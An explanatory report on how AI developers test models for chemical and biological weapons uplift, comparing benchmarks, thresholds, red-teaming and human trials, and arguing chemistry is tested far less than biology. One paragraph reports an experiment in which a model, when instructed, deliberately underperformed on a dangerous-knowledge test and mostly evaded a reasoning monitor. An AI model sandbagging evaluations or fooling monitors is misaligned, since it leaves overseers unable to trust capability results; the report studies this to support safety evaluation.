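# Why AI developers test for biological weapons risk more thoroughly than for chemical weapons risk

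## How AI developers assess chemical and biological weapons risk

Companies that build large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, test new models for dangerous abilities before releasing them, including whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. The same ability that lets a model explain a failed experiment to a graduate student could help someone trying to make a weapon. Developers try to find this out before millions of people have access, so that they can have safeguards ready if they are needed.

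AI companies first wrote policies on severe risks voluntarily. They started publishing them in September 2023, and twelve companies had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and follow such a policy. The policies focus on very large harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A poisoning that kills a dozen people falls far below that threshold, though OpenAI adds that its safeguards also address many lesser harms.

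### Uplift

Developers want to know how much uplift a model gives, meaning how much it helps a person towards a harmful goal beyond what other available tools already provide. To use a harmless example, suppose 100 people who have never baked try to make croissants with a cookbook and a search engine, and 30 produce something edible. Another 100 beginners get the same tools plus an AI model, and 45 succeed. The uplift is 15 extra successes per hundred people. The model's ability to produce a croissant recipe hardly matters here, since the cookbook has one too. The difference might come from beginners being able to send the model a photo of the dough and learn that the butter has melted.

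The size of the uplift depends on the comparison. OpenAI compares what people can do with a model to what they could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before chatbots like ChatGPT existed. Because this baseline is fixed, a new model's measured uplift doesn't shrink just because last year's model was already helpful. Uplift also depends on who gets the help. An expert gains nothing from basic advice but might gain something from help with inventing a new weapon. Developers worry about models helping experts in this way, and also about models helping beginners make known weapons.

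### From quizzes to trials with people

Developers estimate uplift with methods ranging from cheap quizzes to expensive experiments. Only the most expensive method measures uplift directly, while the others measure something developers hope correlates with it.

Multiple-choice benchmarks are the cheapest tests to run, so a developer can repeat them on every version of a model. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, has one on laboratory virology. Each question describes a situation in the lab, sometimes with a picture, and lists several statements. A response earns credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Virologists averaged about 22%. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model released in September 2026, scored about 56%, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) (a system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing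 its tests and safeguards). Claude Opus 5 scored 59%, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. But a quiz can't show whether a beginner would know what to ask or could do the lab work that the answer describes. A quiz also stops distinguishing between models once they reach its ceiling. OpenAI is considering retiring one on tacit knowledge (practical skill that is learned by doing and hard to write down) because models may have reached that point.

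Questions that require a written answer, rather than a choice from a list, are closer to what a person stuck in a laboratory would ask. One such test by OpenAI used 108 questions about errors in published lab procedures, which 19 scientists with PhDs also answered. The expert at the 80th percentile scored 54%, and Astra scored 41%. Another test used 156 questions that scientists wrote about procedures from their own labs that were not available online. The 80th-percentile expert among the 12 who took it scored 36%, and Astra scored 48%. Astra therefore did better relative to experts on the unpublished procedures than on the published ones, the opposite of what one might expect. Some of this difference may be due to which experts took each test. Neither test checked whether the model's advice worked in a laboratory.

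In expert red-teaming, specialists act as the adversary. They take the model through a whole project and question its weak answers, looking for an error that would make the plan fail. Experts can notice possible problems that a test score misses. On one SecureBio test, for example, a version of Astra produced the first response SecureBio had seen earn full credit on both scoring criteria. SecureBio's experts then found possible efficiency and reliability problems in that response, which left its practical value uncertain. However, red-teaming relies on the judgement of a few people and is hard to repeat in the same way on the next model. Experts also can't easily forget what they know, so they may overlook a gap in the model's answers that would stop a beginner.

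Agent tasks give the model tools, such as the ability to run code, and let it work alone for hours. Anthropic had its models plan a 24-hour, $10,000 campaign to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical related protein. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. One run of Opus 5 delivered 17 after giving up on part of the goal, and another delivered nothing and produced no output for its last eight hours. Yet Opus 5 had done about as well as Mythos 5 on Anthropic's automated tests, and slightly better on some of them. A quiz would not have revealed this difference, though three runs are very few and Anthropic notes that it has not repeated the experiment at scale. Agent tasks also don't include a human user, and they usually don't include physical laboratory work.

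Controlled trials test people using a model, rather than the model alone. As in a drug trial, researchers randomly assign volunteers to attempt a task with or without the model, then compare the groups' results. The difference is the uplift. Nobody can ethically run such a trial on a real weapon, so the volunteers attempt a harmless task that requires similar skills, and the researchers have to argue that success at one is informative about the other. Trials are also slow and expensive. Anthropic ran neither trials nor expert red-teaming on Opus 5 because it judged that the model could not do more than Mythos 5 already could. For Astra, OpenAI drew on earlier "wet-lab" trials, in which people do the physical laboratory work, and acknowledges that further trials may change its conclusion.

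### Thresholds, and what follows when a model crosses one

To judge whether a model's test score is too high, developers set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, fixed in advance, that trigger stronger safeguards. Anthropic describes its policy as a set of "if-then" commitments. If a model exceeds a certain level of ability, the company should bring in stricter protection against misuse and against theft of the model.

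OpenAI's thresholds are called High and Critical, and Anthropic's are called CB-1 and CB-2, where CB stands for "chemical and biological". For both companies, the lower threshold covers models that could help beginners make known weapons, and the higher one covers models that could help experts make new ones.

| Threshold | Whom the model would help | What it would help them do |
|---|---|---|
| High (OpenAI) | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats |
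| Critical (OpenAI) | An expert, or nobody at all if the model runs the equipment itself | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete every step of making a regulated or new biological one without a human |
| CB-1 (Anthropic) | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
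| CB-2 (Anthropic) | A well-resourced team that would otherwise have to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists | Design and use new chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic harm |

The definition of Critical emphasizes biological threats more than chemical ones. Its only example of a new threat is a biological agent of the most dangerous class, and its criterion for creating a threat without human involvement covers only biological threats.

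When a model reaches the High level, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place before release, along with matching security controls. At the Critical level, it commits to halting further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be enough. For models it treats as having CB-1 abilities, Anthropic uses automated filters that check conversations in real time and limits who can be exempted from them. It also pays outsiders who find ways past its defences.

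Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic waits for proof that a model has a dangerous ability before taking precautions. In July 2025 ChatGPT Agent became the first product that OpenAI classified as High for biological risk, as Fortune (2025) reported, though OpenAI acknowledged at the time that it had no definitive evidence. Astra scored above OpenAI's cutoffs on three of the four tests for High after OpenAI adjusted for refusals, and the company treats it as High "precautionarily". Anthropic finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether Opus 5 passes CB-1, but applies the protections anyway. In practice, these ratings mean only that the developer can't rule out the ability. The companies make firmer judgments about the upper thresholds. OpenAI concludes that Astra need not count as Critical in this category, and Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 does not cross CB-2.

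The definitions may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, though it still applied the existing thresholds to Astra in September. Google DeepMind calls its equivalent definitions Critical Capability Levels. It added a further tier in some domains in April 2026, according to a post it has since updated (Google DeepMind, 2025).

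### What a model can do and what it refuses to do

All of the methods above are capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. Developers also run refusal tests, which check whether a model declines harmful requests. The two are easy to confuse because both may involve asking a chatbot alarming questions, but a high score is worrying in a capability evaluation and reassuring in a refusal test. OpenAI runs its refusal tests with a fixed set of prompts on biological, violent and cybersecurity topics, written to trick a model into helping, and reports how often the model refuses.

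A model can do very well on a refusal test and still have the dangerous ability, which anyone who gets around the refusals could use. A weak model that refuses nothing would fail the test but give hardly any uplift.

Refusals also make a model's ability harder to measure. Astra scored 63% on OpenAI's quiz about tacit knowledge, below the expert mark of 80%, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted each refusal as correct, the score rose to 90%. The true figure presumably lies between the two, and OpenAI uses the higher one to be safe. Developers can also test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the training that makes it refuse. Anthropic included such a version when it tested Opus 5, and reported the highest score from any version.

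A harder problem to solve is that a model might score below its real ability. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When the instructions also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the answers it had deliberately got wrong. Astra was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that it underperforms without being told to. But OpenAI accepts that it probably couldn't catch such behaviour reliably, which makes a low score on a capability evaluation slightly less reassuring.

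### How a chemical weapon differs from a biological one

A chemical weapon is a toxic substance used to injure or kill. The harm it can do is roughly proportional to how much an attacker makes and releases, so hurting ten times as many people under the same conditions takes about ten times as much. A given quantity poisons fewer people in practice than it could in theory, because much of it never reaches anyone. The substance does not reproduce, and it eventually disperses or breaks down.

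A biological weapon uses a living organism or a virus that causes disease. It multiplies inside the people it infects, so a small amount can do a lot of damage. Some diseases, such as smallpox, also spread from person to person, so the amount released doesn't limit the harm, and an outbreak can keep growing for months in places the attacker never went. By contrast, the bacteria that cause anthrax multiply inside a victim but hardly ever spread between people, so an anthrax attack harms the people the release itself reached, much as a chemical attack does. Toxins such as ricin fall between chemical and biological weapons. They are poisons that living things produce, but they can't multiply, and the treaties on both kinds of weapon cover them.

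Developers mostly ignore these differences in their policies. In METR's comparison, OpenAI and Meta each put chemical and biological weapons in a single category, while Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon also include radiological and nuclear weapons. Magic and G42, two smaller developers, list only biological weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic assess the shared category using virology questions, laboratory procedures and protein designs, all of which belong to biology, and OpenAI openly uses its biological results as the indicator for both kinds of weapon. This leaves open whether biological results can indicate chemical risk, and how much it matters if they can't.

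## How large the gap is in published tests

Developers publish far more biological tests than chemical ones. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported ten biological capability evaluations and no chemical ones. The gap has narrowed since then, mainly because Anthropic now has chemical weapons experts question some of its models. But automated tests are still almost entirely about biology.

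### Counting the tests

The table below lists capability evaluations that four developers have published and leaves out refusal tests. Each set of questions counts as one evaluation.

| Developer and model | Biological evaluations | Chemical evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 10: one trial with people, two rounds of expert red-teaming, three sets of longer tasks and four sets of questions | None |
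| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Human-run evaluations, plus automated tests for both CB-1 and CB-2 | Human-run evaluations only |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 4 sets of questions for the High threshold, plus outside testing by SecureBio | None; OpenAI relies on its biological results |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Several, about 80% of them benchmarks | 1 set of questions |
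| xAI, Grok 4 Fast (September 2025) | 3 sets of questions | 1 set of questions |

The information on Gemini comes from *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a survey of eight developers for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Ho and Berg counted four biological evaluations for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and found that Google DeepMind's testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's testing of Llama 4 were less comprehensive. Google DeepMind and Meta have since released newer models. Ho and Berg found no information about whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested for biological risk. A few months later, xAI was publishing results, including in its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025).

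These counts are too rough to support an exact ratio. Three days of questioning by specialists counts the same as one multiple-choice quiz, and a developer that tests a lot but publishes little looks the same as one that doesn't test. Still, biology is ahead in every row, and a different way of counting probably wouldn't reverse that.

The gap is also much larger in testing than in safeguards. xAI writes that its tests mostly measure knowledge relevant to biological weapons, which it considers the larger danger, but its filters also block requests about chemical weapons, and its refusal test covers both. Anthropic had some protections against chemical misuse for Opus 4, though it hadn't run any chemical tests on the model.

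### Ten biological tests on Claude Opus 4

Opus 4's system card has about 13 pages on biological evaluations and a two-sentence section on chemical risks. In that section, Anthropic explains that it doesn't run its own chemical evaluations because it is prioritizing biology. Its views on chemical risk draw on analysis by the UK AI Security Institute and the US AI Safety Institute, two government bodies that test AI models, but the section doesn't include their findings.

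As with chemistry, Anthropic left nuclear and radiological testing to outsiders, so biology was the exception in getting so much attention. For nuclear and radiological risks, Anthropic had a formal partnership with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. The agency evaluates Anthropic's models and shares only high-level results with the company, to protect sensitive information.

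In the most direct biological test, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, which the consultancy Deloitte then graded. People with only basic internet resources scored an average of 25%, while those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards averaged 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic considered an increase of up to 2.8 times an acceptable risk, and 5 times or more a significant additional risk. All participants made critical errors, with or without the model.

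Even this trial is hard to interpret. Ho and Berg point out that five times the 25% baseline is 125%, so if scores can't exceed 100%, no model could have reached the upper mark on that measure. Anthropic didn't publish the range of possible scores or the grading scheme.

The other tests gave mixed results:

- On one of two long virology tasks, the best of Opus 4's five attempts scored 83%, above the 80% that Anthropic had set as a sign of dangerous ability. On the other task the model scored 72%, which Anthropic treated as a reason to test further.
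- Opus 4 beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well short of the 27 that would have concerned Anthropic. Two earlier Claude models had each managed 18, though Anthropic considers the scores unreliable because people graded the answers by hand.
- Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned the model for three days. They thought it substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but it continued to make errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding.

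Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 could help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and released the model with stricter safeguards as a precaution. At the time, one threshold covered all four types of weapon, so evidence from biology alone could trigger it. But the new safeguards focused particularly on biological risk, which shows that a shared threshold doesn't guarantee the same protection against chemical weapons.

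Ho and Berg think the precaution was largely justified, although they don't consider the existing tests strong evidence that models can enable amateurs to make biological weapons. None of the ten tests involved physical laboratory work, and they barely covered whether someone could get access to a suitable laboratory. Biology had far more testing than chemistry, but not enough to settle whether models can give amateurs this ability.

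### How Anthropic added chemistry

Anthropic's reports changed little at first. The *Claude 4 1 System Card*, an addendum for a slightly updated model, has results for biology but none for chemistry. The Opus 4.5 card, published in November 2025, has one heading on chemical risks and ten on biological results, and the Opus 4.6 card, published in February 2026, follows the same pattern (Anthropic, 2026).

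By April 2026 Anthropic had begun to evaluate chemistry, and its card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on chemical evaluations and safeguards. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of that part of the card, two experts in defence against chemical weapons questioned the model and concluded, much like the biology experts, that it was useful for speeding up work but couldn't produce new insights. Anthropic also kept filters for the chemical weapons content it considered most important to block.

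This was a real change from Opus 4, though the biological testing of Mythos Preview went much further. It included expert red-teaming, two trials with people, and automated tests for both thresholds. One automated test measured how well the model could predict what a biological sequence does, and Anthropic compared the model's scores with those of people who apply machine learning to biology. On average Mythos Preview did better than the 75th percentile of top candidates in the US job market, but it didn't consistently match the 90th, as *Section 2* reports. Anthropic can run that test on its next model and see whether the score has passed the 90th percentile, a comparison it can't make with two chemists' opinions.

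For Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic reported human-run evaluations under a heading that covers both biology and chemistry, but the heading for automated evaluations covers only biology. Apparently only three experts gave feedback on the model's ability to help with chemical weapons. Anthropic judged, with some acknowledged uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. For chemistry, the judgement that the model couldn't help experts invent new weapons therefore depended heavily on feedback from a few people.

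Both automated tests for CB-2 were biological. In one, the model had to predict how RNA sequences behave and design new ones. In the other, it had to predict whether altered versions of a gene therapy virus's shell could still package genetic material. The RNA test was Anthropic's newest automated CB-2 test and dates from its May 2026 card for Opus 4.8.

Anthropic did run an automated test of organic chemistry problems on Mythos 5.1, but it put the results in the chapter on what the model is good at, alongside other tests of its usefulness in the life sciences. The card's summary lists organic chemistry among the areas where Mythos 5.1 does especially well.

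Counting general organic chemistry only as a test of usefulness, on the grounds that it measures weapons risk poorly, would hold chemistry to a stricter standard than Anthropic applied to biology when it tested Opus 4. One of Anthropic's ten biological evaluations used questions from LAB-Bench, a benchmark for biology research assistants that Ho and Berg note wasn't designed to measure dangerous abilities. If general biology questions can help show that a model is too weak to be dangerous, general chemistry questions might too.

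Another drawback of relying on people for chemical testing is that developers don't run human evaluations on every model. Anthropic ran none on Opus 5. If its automated risk tests were all biological, as they were for Mythos 5.1, it had no new chemical evidence when it made its decision about the model. Unless chemical and biological abilities always improve together, this process could miss a model that improved only in chemistry.

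The most recent change came with Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic announced on 9 November 2026 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The human-run exercises in the model's card included a scenario about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and another about rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics. According to results quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the card, 13 of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth scenario said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model.

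The rare-earth scenario might be a harmless substitute for work on chemical weapons, since separating these metals from one another is mostly a chemistry problem. If so, chemistry now has a human-run exercise as large as the one in biology, and the gap is considerably narrower. But microbes are also used to extract rare earths, so the scenario might be partly or wholly biological.

In either case, it's unclear what result would have worried Anthropic, and having more people take part in chemical exercises wouldn't solve this problem. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report had yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of CB-2, but wants Anthropic to specify what score would cross the threshold.

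### What Epoch AI's survey found

Much of the biological testing consists of benchmarks, which Ho and Berg define as sets of closed questions that a computer can mark. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. These are shares of each company's own total, so a higher share doesn't necessarily mean that a company ran more benchmarks.

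Benchmarks let people compare models from different companies and see how quickly they are improving. But Ho and Berg argue that only low scores are easy to interpret, since a model that can't answer basic questions about laboratory work is unlikely to help anyone much. Models now score highly on most public biological benchmarks, so these tests are much less reassuring than they used to be.

Benchmarks also vary in quality. Of the three that developers use most often, Ho and Berg consider SecureBio's virology test substantially more informative than the others, because its questions cover practical laboratory problems and the answers are hard to find online. They are less impressed by LAB-Bench. In one part, models must find errors that the designers inserted into published procedures, but an attacker could look up the correct procedure. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is the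 only one of the three with a chemistry section, and its questions often remind Ho and Berg of a science quiz.

A similar survey of chemical evaluations would cover very few. For the models in the table, it would include the WMDP questions that Google DeepMind and xAI used and the judgements of Anthropic's experts. Chemistry has fewer tests than biology, and the one benchmark that developers use for it, WMDP, is among those Ho and Berg find least informative.

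### The public chemical benchmarks

Even WMDP, a benchmark shared by both fields, has about three times as many multiple-choice questions on biology (1,273) as on chemistry (408). It tests knowledge rather than refusal. Its designers built it partly to help with "unlearning", which means removing dangerous knowledge from a model after training. Researchers can use the questions to check whether a model's score drops after the procedure. If the questions resemble those in a textbook, that doesn't matter much for this purpose, but it matters more when a developer uses them to judge whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

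According to xAI, Grok 4 Fast answered 85.2% of WMDP's biology questions and 77.5% of its chemistry questions correctly. Ho and Berg think that models have largely reached the benchmark's ceiling. Grok 4 Fast still got more than a fifth of the chemistry questions wrong, so a later model could score higher, but a higher score would be hard to interpret. In the notes to a chart of benchmark results, Ho and Berg cite human scores for the biology section but none for the chemistry section. Without a human score, it's unclear whether 77.5% is better than most chemists would manage or worse than a good student would.

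The other public chemistry benchmarks were built for other purposes. ChemBench tests general chemistry knowledge with more than 2,700 questions, most of which have nothing to do with weapons. On average, the best models did better than the best human chemists tested, though they still got some basic questions wrong. A high score shows that a model knows a lot of chemistry, which is also what a student or a drug company would want from it.

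ChemSafetyBench is much larger, with more than 30,000 items. Its questions cover the properties of chemicals, whether particular uses are legal, and how to make substances. It scores answers for safety as well as accuracy, which makes it awkward to use as a capability evaluation, since a model may refuse questions it could answer.

SOSBench mainly tests whether models refuse harmful requests. It has 3,000 such requests, based on laws and regulations, across six scientific fields including chemistry and biology. A developer could use it to check whether a model refuses harmful chemistry requests as reliably as harmful biology requests.

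None of these benchmarks is a chemical equivalent of SecureBio's virology test. ChemBench comes closest because it compares models with experts, but it doesn't focus on the laboratory problems someone would face while trying to make something dangerous. WMDP's chemistry section covers dangerous knowledge, but mostly the kind a textbook could provide. A developer that wanted to test chemistry as thoroughly as biology would therefore have to create much of the test material itself.

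### What developers and governments don't publish

Developers leave a lot out of their reports, partly for good reasons. Details of how a model helped with a weapon could help an attacker, and Anthropic withholds some of its thresholds and results because they are sensitive. It shares the complete assessment with the outside organizations that test its models. But Ho and Berg doubt that security explains every omission. Developers could say who did the red-teaming and how hard they tried to get the best performance out of a model without helping anyone make a weapon. Ho and Berg also note that a company may have an incentive to test or report too little, since a worrying result means extra work and possible delays.

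This lack of detail may be a bigger problem for chemical testing because it depends so heavily on expert judgement. Outsiders can read sample questions from a benchmark and judge their quality. They have much less to examine when the published result is that two or three experts found a model useful but unoriginal. A reader would want to know what the experts asked, how long they spent and whether they disagreed.

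Governments may also have run unpublished chemical tests. In May 2024 the UK AI Security Institute reported that several of five unnamed models answered more than 600 expert-written chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhD-level training. Its analysis of chemical risk also informed Anthropic's views when the company released Opus 4, but the model's system card doesn't describe the tests behind that analysis. The gap in actual testing may therefore be smaller than the gap in published testing, though outsiders can't tell by how much.

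## The case for testing biology first

Developers who concentrate on biology argue mainly that a biological attack could do far more harm than a chemical one. OpenAI states this most directly, in a footnote to its Preparedness Framework of April 2025. The company promises safeguards against both kinds of weapon but prioritizes biological capability evaluations because of the "higher potential severity of biological threats relative to chemical ones". It uses the results to decide whether a model has reached High or Critical for the combined biological and chemical category.

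A High rating triggers safeguards for the whole category, so a model that does well on virology questions also gets protections against chemical misuse. A separate chemical test would change the rating only if a model became dangerous in chemistry before it became dangerous in biology. For a model that OpenAI already treats as High, such as Astra, a chemistry score wouldn't add or remove safeguards. OpenAI doesn't state this argument, but it may be the best defence of the rule, provided that biological results are a reasonable guide to chemical ability. Even then, a chemical test could help OpenAI decide what its chemical safeguards need to block.

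OpenAI sometimes uses "biology" to mean both biology and chemistry. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), it says that a model with High capability in biology could help novices create "biological or chemical threats".

OpenAI has kept the rule so far, repeating the footnote almost word for word in its September 2026 system card for Astra. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document on how the company complies with AI laws in California and the European Union, also gives biology priority for the same reason. The planned rewrite of the Preparedness Framework could change the rule, but Constantin reports that both events behind the rewrite concerned cybersecurity. OpenAI was still assigning the same ratings in November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

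### Five criteria for a risk worth tracking

OpenAI tracks a risk most closely if it meets five criteria, which draw partly on a similar framework by Meta. OpenAI applies them to biology and chemistry together, but applying them to each field separately shows which criteria support testing biology first.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Biology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A path by which advanced AI could lead to severe harm | A model helps someone produce a disease that spreads | A model helps someone make and release enough poison to injure thousands |
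| Measurable | Tests, existing or new, that closely track the potential for that harm | Many tests, none of them conclusive | Few tests, though developers could build more |
| Severe | A plausible scenario in which thousands of people die or suffer grave injury, or the damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars | A contagious disease could go far beyond this | Possible, but the attacker would need to make and release a lot |
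| Net new | An outcome that people couldn't achieve with the tools of 2021, at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker | A deliberate pandemic would be new | Chemical attacks are not new, but a beginner causing mass casualties would be |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel immediately, or that nobody can feasibly prevent once it has begun | Slow to appear, but hard to stop once it spreads | Often felt within minutes or hours |

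Three of the criteria do little to distinguish biological from chemical weapons. A model could plausibly help with either kind. Chemical attacks tend to meet the last criterion by being fast, and biological attacks by being hard to stop. Biology has more and better tests, but OpenAI only asks whether someone could construct a suitable test. The shortage of chemical tests is also partly a result of putting biology first, so using it to justify that priority would be circular.

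Biological and chemical weapons differ much more clearly in severity. Suppose one attacker infects ten people with a contagious disease and another poisons ten people. If each infected person infects two others and nobody intervenes, the tenth round of infections alone adds more than 10,000 cases, while the number of people poisoned stays at ten. Real outbreaks don't grow this steadily, because people change their behaviour and health authorities respond, and many diseases don't spread this well. But a biological attacker could still pass OpenAI's threshold of thousands of victims after a small release.

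The requirement that a harm be "net new" also favours testing biology first, though less than it first appears. People made and used chemical weapons long before 2021, so a small chemical attack is not a new outcome. An attack that killed thousands would be new for a lone beginner, but it would also be much harder to carry out. It is therefore difficult for a chemical attack to be both new and feasible. A deliberate pandemic would be both new and severe. However, OpenAI counts an outcome as new if AI makes it possible for a different kind of attacker or at a lower cost. A model that let one person do what had previously taken a well-funded group could therefore meet the requirement in chemistry as well as in biology.

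The result also depends on OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. The company says it chose a high one so that the worst risks get attention "commensurate with their magnitude". The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has to meet legal requirements, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. Many more chemical attacks would meet that threshold, which makes it much harder to argue that chemical weapons are barely a severe risk. OpenAI can still consistently put biology first, because it could cause the worst disasters.

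### A Critical threshold written with pandemics in mind

The argument from severity fits OpenAI's Critical threshold better than its High threshold. OpenAI warns that a new threat at the Critical level could kill millions and that society would have few defences against it. Part of its planned response is to contribute to "pandemic preparedness". The tests match this description, as all four that OpenAI now uses for the Critical threshold are about biology. They include predicting how a small change to a protein affects what it does.

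OpenAI's definition of a Critical model used to include chemistry more clearly. Under an earlier version, quoted in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024), a model was Critical if it could help anyone create a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat, or if it could complete the work of creating a regulated or new threat of any of these kinds without a human. In the 2025 version, OpenAI moved help for beginners with known threats down to High and limited it to biological and chemical threats. It also limited the clause about working without a human to biological threats.

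A model that could run laboratory equipment and produce a known, regulated chemical weapon by itself would have counted as Critical under the old wording, but the new wording doesn't clearly cover it. Helping an expert develop a new chemical weapon might still qualify, because the definition refers to a "highly dangerous novel threat vector" and gives a dangerous biological agent only as an example. The class of agents in that example includes anthrax, so even the example isn't limited to contagious agents.

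OpenAI describes the danger at the High level as more frequent biological or chemical attacks by terrorists using known threats. The number of attacks therefore matters as well as the size of the worst one. Someone could accept that only biology can cause a pandemic and still think that frequent chemical attacks by beginners would deserve a test of their own. The High threshold matters most in practice at the moment because OpenAI treats Astra as having reached it.

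### Spread and falling barriers

*Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains Anthropic's concern more fully and gives two main reasons for it. First, the effects of a virus could spread far beyond the original target, which Anthropic considers a difference in kind from weapons with "more local effects". Second, Anthropic thinks biological weapons are becoming easier to make. Genetic material costs less to order than it used to, laboratory supplies come in standard kits, and ordinary equipment is easy to get. The difficulty and expense of getting these things used to offer some unplanned protection. As that protection weakens, lack of knowledge becomes a larger share of what still stops an attacker, and a model can supply knowledge.

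Anthropic compares biological weapons with other weapons only in its point about spread. Chemical weapons are presumably among those with more local effects, though Anthropic mentions them in the post only as part of the wider group that includes nuclear and radiological weapons. Falling barriers would be a reason to test biology before chemistry only if chemical weapons weren't getting easier to make at a similar rate. Anthropic doesn't discuss whether they are, which depends partly on how well governments control the ingredients.

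Anthropic also points to how quickly models have improved. Within a year, Claude went from scoring below experts on SecureBio's virology test to scoring comfortably above them. The laboratory evidence was weaker. In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot in which eight people followed basic biology procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet, and found no sign of uplift. Both groups did surprisingly well, which Anthropic takes as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many people think. That would make biological weapons more worrying in general, but it would also leave less for a model to add, at least on simple procedures. Eight people are too few to make either conclusion very secure.

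Anthropic says it is concerned about biological attacks because they would be extremely harmful, even though they are unlikely, and it acknowledges that its own staff disagree about the size of the risk. This argument is easier to defend than a claim that biological attacks are likely. It also means that a comparison with chemical weapons has to include likelihood as well as severity. If chemical attacks are much more likely, that could offset some of the difference in severity.

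The likelihood of an attack depends on who might misuse a model and under what conditions, as well as on what the model can do. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) separates these factors for cyberattacks, and the same distinction applies to weapons. A group may prefer a weapon because its members already know how to make it, or because they want to hurt particular people without starting an outbreak that could reach their own families. In its footnote, OpenAI justifies prioritizing biology by potential severity and doesn't mention likelihood.

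In its 2025 post, OpenAI gives another reason to act early on biology, saying that it would be unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how strong the safeguards should be. Developers often learn from failures, for example by strengthening a filter after someone gets past it, but a pandemic might do most of its damage before anyone could apply the lesson. A chemical attack could also be terrible, but it would usually end without spreading to new places, and developers could respond before the next one. It therefore makes sense to look for weaknesses in the biological safeguards first.

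### The argument from scarcity

This matters mainly because developers can't test everything thoroughly. Pannu and colleagues, most of whom work at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, argue that testing for every possible biological accident or misdeed, however minor, would be impossibly broad, and that acting on the results would restrict useful research and leave public health less prepared. They want evaluations to concentrate on abilities that could lead to human pandemics, or to similar disasters among animals, plants or the wider environment.

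Their paper ranks risks within biology and doesn't compare biology with chemistry, but its reasoning applies to chemistry too. If evaluators should set aside most biological dangers because they are too small, it would be odd to spend the time saved on a chemical danger of the same size. A very strict reader might leave out chemical weapons altogether, since they can't cause a pandemic. OpenAI doesn't go that far, because it counts attacks with thousands of victims as severe harms.

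Testing is limited partly by the supply of skilled people. To test its safeguards, OpenAI needs people who can get around a model's defences and people who can tell whether the resulting answer is dangerous. It finds that most expert red-teamers don't know enough about biological risk to judge the answers, and most biologists have little experience of getting around safeguards, so it puts the two groups together for the most sophisticated exercises. Adding chemistry would mean finding another set of specialists and teaching them to work with red-teamers, possibly while a new model is waiting for release.

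Biology also had a head start because scientists and officials have spent decades working out which biological research could be dangerous. Pannu and colleagues use seven categories from US policy on such research to suggest what AI evaluations should look for. They advise against building tests around lists of dangerous organisms, because a list can miss new threats and create false confidence. A chemical test built only from the lists under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), the treaty that bans chemical weapons, would presumably have the same weakness. Developers who start with biology can therefore use more of the existing work on which abilities to test for, and get useful results sooner.

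The scarcity argument is a convincing reason to begin with biology. If a team has time for only one test, and a mistake in biology would do far more harm than a mistake in chemistry, the team should test biology. The argument is harder to apply once the team has time for more tests.

### How much should second place get?

Putting biology first doesn't determine how much testing chemistry should get, because developers can test biology first and still test chemistry. How soon they get to chemistry depends on how many risks are waiting to be tested and how much another tester would help with each one.

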